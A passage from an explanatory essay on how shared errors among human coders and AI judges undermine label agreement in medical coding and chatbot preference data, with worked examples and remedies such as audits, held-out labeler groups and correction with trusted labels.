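The method can do all this without an answer key because it assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, one coder's mistakes don't help predict another's. Any agreement beyond chance must then come from the true answer, so a coder who often agrees with the others must be accurate. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives the formulas for three medical tests, concludes that the estimates have no basis when this assumption fails.

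### When every coder follows the same bad rule

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have heart failure, and all five coders record it for every one of them. The hospital also tells its coders to record heart failure whenever a doctor mentions it as a possibility, so they record it for another 100 patients who don't have it.

| | Has heart failure | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| All five coders record it | 200 | 100 |
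| No coder records it | 0 | 700 |

The coders agree on every chart, so kappa is 1, but only 200 of the 300 codes are right, a precision of 67 percent. The Dawid–Skene method would estimate that 30 percent of the patients have heart failure and that no coder makes mistakes. Adding fifty more coders who follow the same rule would not change any of these figures.

Voting can fail even when coders make mistakes independently. If a misleading phrase gives each of five coders a 60 percent chance of error on a chart, the majority will be wrong 68 percent of the time.

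Statisticians can add shared errors to the model, but the labels often contain too little information to estimate them. Three coders answering yes or no can produce eight patterns of labels, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The basic model already needs all seven to estimate how common the condition is and two error rates for each coder. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that adding a term for shared error between medical tests left the model without a unique solution.

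With five coders, an analyst has 31 independent numbers to estimate 11 unknowns, so they can also look for errors that two coders share and the other three don't. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* still recommends deciding in advance which tests are likely to share errors, based on how they work. For coders, that would mean knowing who learned from the same manager or manual. An analyst still can't distinguish a habit common to all five coders from the truth.

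The method can still be better than the usual alternative of treating one imperfect test as the truth, which developers do whenever they score a model against one hospital's codes. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than the usual alternative did.

Shared errors are a particular problem when developers replace human labelers with AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into an equivalent number of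 independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges on the panel gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid–Skene, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

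A more varied panel may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. People did somewhat better in Kohli's tests, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

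### Could stress shift preference labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about preference labels. They suggest that raters under sustained stress, perhaps because they also review violent or abusive material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. This is only a hypothesis, as they have no data from raters, and most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderators, not from people comparing chatbot responses.

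The same arithmetic would apply to any habit that pushes raters in one direction. Suppose raters usually choose the comforting response 50 percent of the time, but stressed raters, who supply 20 percent of the labels, choose it 65 percent of the time. The overall rate rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, to 53 percent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 53 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 50.

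That shift would put the comforting response 0.12 points ahead in the reward model's scores, and training could enlarge that lead as it enlarges a slight preference for lists.

Shared working conditions can also make a dataset seem more informative than it is. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration because nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

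One proposed way to detect labeler practice is to look for choices that drift during a work session or shift among many raters at once. Drift that remained after accounting for the topic, the chatbot version and changes in the instructions would support the hypothesis that labeler practice affects the labels. Stable labels would weaken it. Outside researchers often can't run these checks because many datasets don't reliably identify the rater.

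### Tests that can expose a shared habit

Developers can learn much more by having several institutions label the same items. Patient-mover studies follow people to new regions to separate the effects of patients and places, and here the charts can move instead. Suppose coders at hospitals A and B each code a sample of both hospitals' charts, with these average numbers of diagnoses per chart:

| | A's charts | B's charts |
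|---|---|---|
| A's coders | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B's coders | 4.8 | 4.0 |

In ordinary data, where each hospital codes its own charts, hospital A would record 2.0 more diagnoses per patient than hospital B. When coders from both hospitals code the same charts, A's coders record 1.0 to 1.2 more than B's, so differences between the coders account for at least half of the gap. The rest comes from the charts, which reflect both how sick the patients are and how much the doctors write down. This test can't show which hospital's coding is right, and it wouldn't detect a habit that coders at both hospitals share.

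A second test is to train the model without one group's labels and then score it against them. The group should be an entire hospital or labeling company, because holding out some raters from a single pool, as OpenAI did, can't reveal a habit that the whole pool shares. A lower score on the held-out group's labels could still come from different patients or requests, unless both groups also label some of the same items.

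Developers can also compare labels before and after a rule change. Patients' health rarely changes overnight, so a sudden jump in codes on the day a new rule takes effect probably comes from the rule. Measured error can also shift suddenly, as when Medicare's auditors stopped counting unreported diagnoses. In preference data, though, new instructions may come with a new version of the chatbot, so the responses being labeled change too.

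A developer can mix a fixed set of old answer pairs into the raters' work before and after changing their instructions. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60 percent of 200 such pairs under the old instructions and 70 percent under the new ones. If the choices are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so a 10-point change would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

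Only outside evidence can show that a label everyone agrees on is wrong. In the heart failure example, a researcher could pick 100 of the 300 coded patients at random and give them an ultrasound of the heart. About 67 would have heart failure, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal the bad rule. For chatbot answers, a checker could look up the correct drug dose or run the code.

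The outside evidence can also have gaps. Doctors mostly order heart ultrasounds when they already suspect a problem, so a researcher who relied on existing scans would learn little about patients whose doctors never suspected heart failure.

### Clearer rules

An explicit coding framework can produce high agreement, at least on short texts. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues (2024) wanted labels for training language models on Swiss general practice records, so they reduced the roughly 70,000 codes of ICD-10 to 105 that mattered to local researchers. Two physicians then independently coded 26,980 lines that 27 general practitioners had written in their patients' diagnosis lists.

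Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the 105 codes and between 0.61 and 0.80 for another 28. The physicians could use a code only if a line clearly named a diagnosis, and otherwise had to choose "no diagnosis," which they did for 56.3 percent of lines. They agreed on that choice for 93 percent of lines, compared with more than 98 percent for every other code.

These are good results, but nobody coded the same lines without the framework, so we can't tell how much it helped. A short line is also much easier to code than a hospital chart, and one of the two physicians had helped choose the codes. Some of the agreement probably came from how broad the codes are, since a single code covers everything from scoliosis to nonspecific back pain. Wallnöfer and colleagues also point out that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and that their data may contain wrong labels even after the two physicians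 settle their differences.

There is better evidence for preference labels that guidance improves the resulting model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check preference data in three ways, then trained a reward model on each version of the data. The scores are averages across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
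| No human checking (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs. Before the checking, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so most of the 0.7-point gain from descriptions and guidelines could come from differences in the data. The further 2.1-point gain from the full protocol is harder to explain that way.

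The protocol required annotators to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts, and to have a language model run any code. These steps add outside evidence to the labeling, so they can improve validity as well as agreement. The guidelines alone may increase agreement without improving validity. A language model drafted them, and although the annotators edited the draft, any tendency in that model's output could have influenced every label.

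### Second coders and audits for omissions

In double labeling with adjudication, two people label each item and a third settles any disagreement. This works well against random slips. Suppose two coders each make one yes-or-no decision per chart and are wrong 10 percent of the time. They disagree on 18 percent of charts, and a third coder with the same error rate gets a tenth of those wrong. The final error rate is 2.8 percent, made up of the 1 percent of charts that both coders got wrong and the 1.8 percent that the adjudicator got wrong. A majority vote among all three on every chart would give the same error rate, but adjudication takes much less work because the third coder sees only the disputed charts.

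An adjudicator who sees only disagreements would never see the 100 false heart failure codes. Wallnöfer and colleagues also caution that an arbitrator isn't a perfect standard and may introduce a new bias. In the audit of the ACI-Bench notes, the arbitrated codes were not clearly better than those that came largely from one person. Adjudication therefore improves agreement, but it improves validity only where the first two labelers make different mistakes. A developer could find some of the shared mistakes by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the charts on which both coders agreed.

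Audits can find missing codes only if they include charts without the code. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a heart failure code, and an auditor uses heart ultrasounds to check 100 patients with the code and 100 without it. The auditor finds heart failure in 67 of the first group and 5 of the second. At these rates, 201 of the 300 coded patients and 35 of the 700 others would have heart failure, so the codes capture 201 of 236 cases, or about 85 percent.

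The estimate of 35 missed cases is very rough, because 5 out of 100 is consistent with anything from about 5 to 65 missed cases among the 700. Having a model flag suspicious charts, as the Danish researchers did, finds more omissions but doesn't show how common they are overall. Auditors who read only the charts can't catch a doctor's wrong diagnosis.

A mistake in a response that every rater overlooked is the closest equivalent in preference data to an omission in medical coding, so an audit should include pairs on which all the raters agreed.

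### Records of who labeled what

A useful record would include a code number for the labeler, their employer, the version of the instructions, the date and what the labeler could see. Without this record, nobody can hold out a group or compare labels across a rule change, though keeping it doesn't make the labels more consistent or accurate. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often have timestamps but usually lack information on raters' workload, breaks and earlier assignments.

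Developers can also use such records to condition a model on a site's style, which raised F1 on outpatient notes in the Amazon experiments. This improves agreement with that site, but it doesn't make the codes more valid unless someone has checked the site's style against outside evidence, because a model conditioned on the style of a hospital that upcodes will upcode too.

### Predicting how people will split

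When people have good reasons to disagree, a developer may not want to reduce the disagreement. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A, the developer can train the model to predict 60 percent instead of recording a win for A. The Dawid–Skene method is a poor choice for this because it assumes each item has one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to two sets of safety ratings, and it assigned more than 99 percent probability to a single answer on 92 percent of items in one set and 98 percent in the other.

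A standard reward model can learn a 60–40 split, but only as a small difference in score, about 0.41 points, which doesn't show whether the raters were nearly indifferent or firmly divided. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a model that predicts both an average score, r, and a spread, s, for each response:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

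Here Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Preferences alone can't determine both the averages and the spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every probability the same.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two rough judgments of each response on its own: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. A response with an 84 percent chance of clearing the low bar and a 50 percent chance of clearing the high one has an average score of 1 and a spread of 1. If the chance of clearing the low bar is 98 percent instead, the average is still 1 but the spread is only about 0.5, so opinions of the response vary less.

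Adding judgments from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had mixed results for a model trained on MultiPref. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for a standard reward model. On PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, its accuracy was 58.2 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for the standard model. The standard model didn't have DeepSeek's judgments, so some of the gain on RewardBench could come from the information in them rather than from a better account of disagreement.

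Predicting the distribution of raters' labels can give a more valid picture of what people think, provided the raters resemble the people the developer cares about. It isn't meant to make raters agree.

### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

Developers can often afford a few careful human labels and many cheap ones from an AI model. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70 percent of 10,000 pairs. On a random sample of 500 of those pairs, the AI also picks it 70 percent of the time, but experts pick it only 60 percent of the time. Subtracting that 10-point difference from the AI's overall rate gives an estimate that experts would pick the longer answer in 60 percent of all the pairs.

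The correction is noisy when there are few trusted labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it, accepting some bias in return for less noise. In their method, a weight, a, determines how much of the cheap labels' bias to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. With a very large supply of cheap labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S / n)

B is the size of the bias that the cheap labels add to the training signal, n is the number of trusted labels used at each step, and S measures the noise in each trusted label's correction. If B² equals S / n, the best weight is 0.5. Using four times as many trusted labels raises it to 0.8.

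Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models. They kept the trusted label for 5 percent of the training pairs and had other reward models label the rest. Those models' errors were concentrated on style, such as length and formatting. The last three columns show accuracy on new pairs.

| Cheap labels' agreement with trusted ones | Trusted labels only | Both, uncorrected | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
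| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simply pooling poor cheap labels with the trusted ones did harm, and the correction prevented that. In the last row, the cheap labels matched the trusted ones only half the time, which is no better than coin flips, yet adding them raised accuracy by 5 points over the trusted labels alone. Part of that improvement must come from something other than information in the cheap labels, perhaps luck or steadier training.

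The method treats the trusted labels as correct, and the test measured accuracy against labels of the same kind. The method makes cheap labels agree more with trusted ones, which improves validity only if the trusted ones are better. If a hospital's senior coders followed the same bad rule, using their labels to correct an AI's heart failure codes would restore all 100 false cases. Trusted labels for heart failure should come from a source that doesn't depend on the rule, such as heart ultrasounds.

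### When no outside fact settles the answer

Nobody can look up which of two poems is better, so each remedy needs a substitute for that fact. Choosing the substitute usually involves deciding whose judgment counts.

| Remedy | What it needs when there is no fact to check |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules | A stated purpose for the labels, and intended users who accept that the rules serve it |
| Double labeling and adjudication | An adjudicator who corrects misreadings but leaves differences in taste alone |
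| Audits for omissions | A list of things that a careful rater should have noticed |
| Labeler records | Repeated judgments from the same person, to tell a stable preference from a passing one |
| Conditioning on style | A choice, by the user or the developer, of whose style to follow |
| Predicting a distribution | Raters who are representative of the people the chatbot will serve |
| Correction with trusted labels | A reason to trust one group's preferences over another's |

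When a comparison involves both accuracy and readability, as with two answers about a drug dose, raters could give one label for accuracy and another for readability. The developer could then check the accuracy label against a reference book and keep the full range of opinion on readability.
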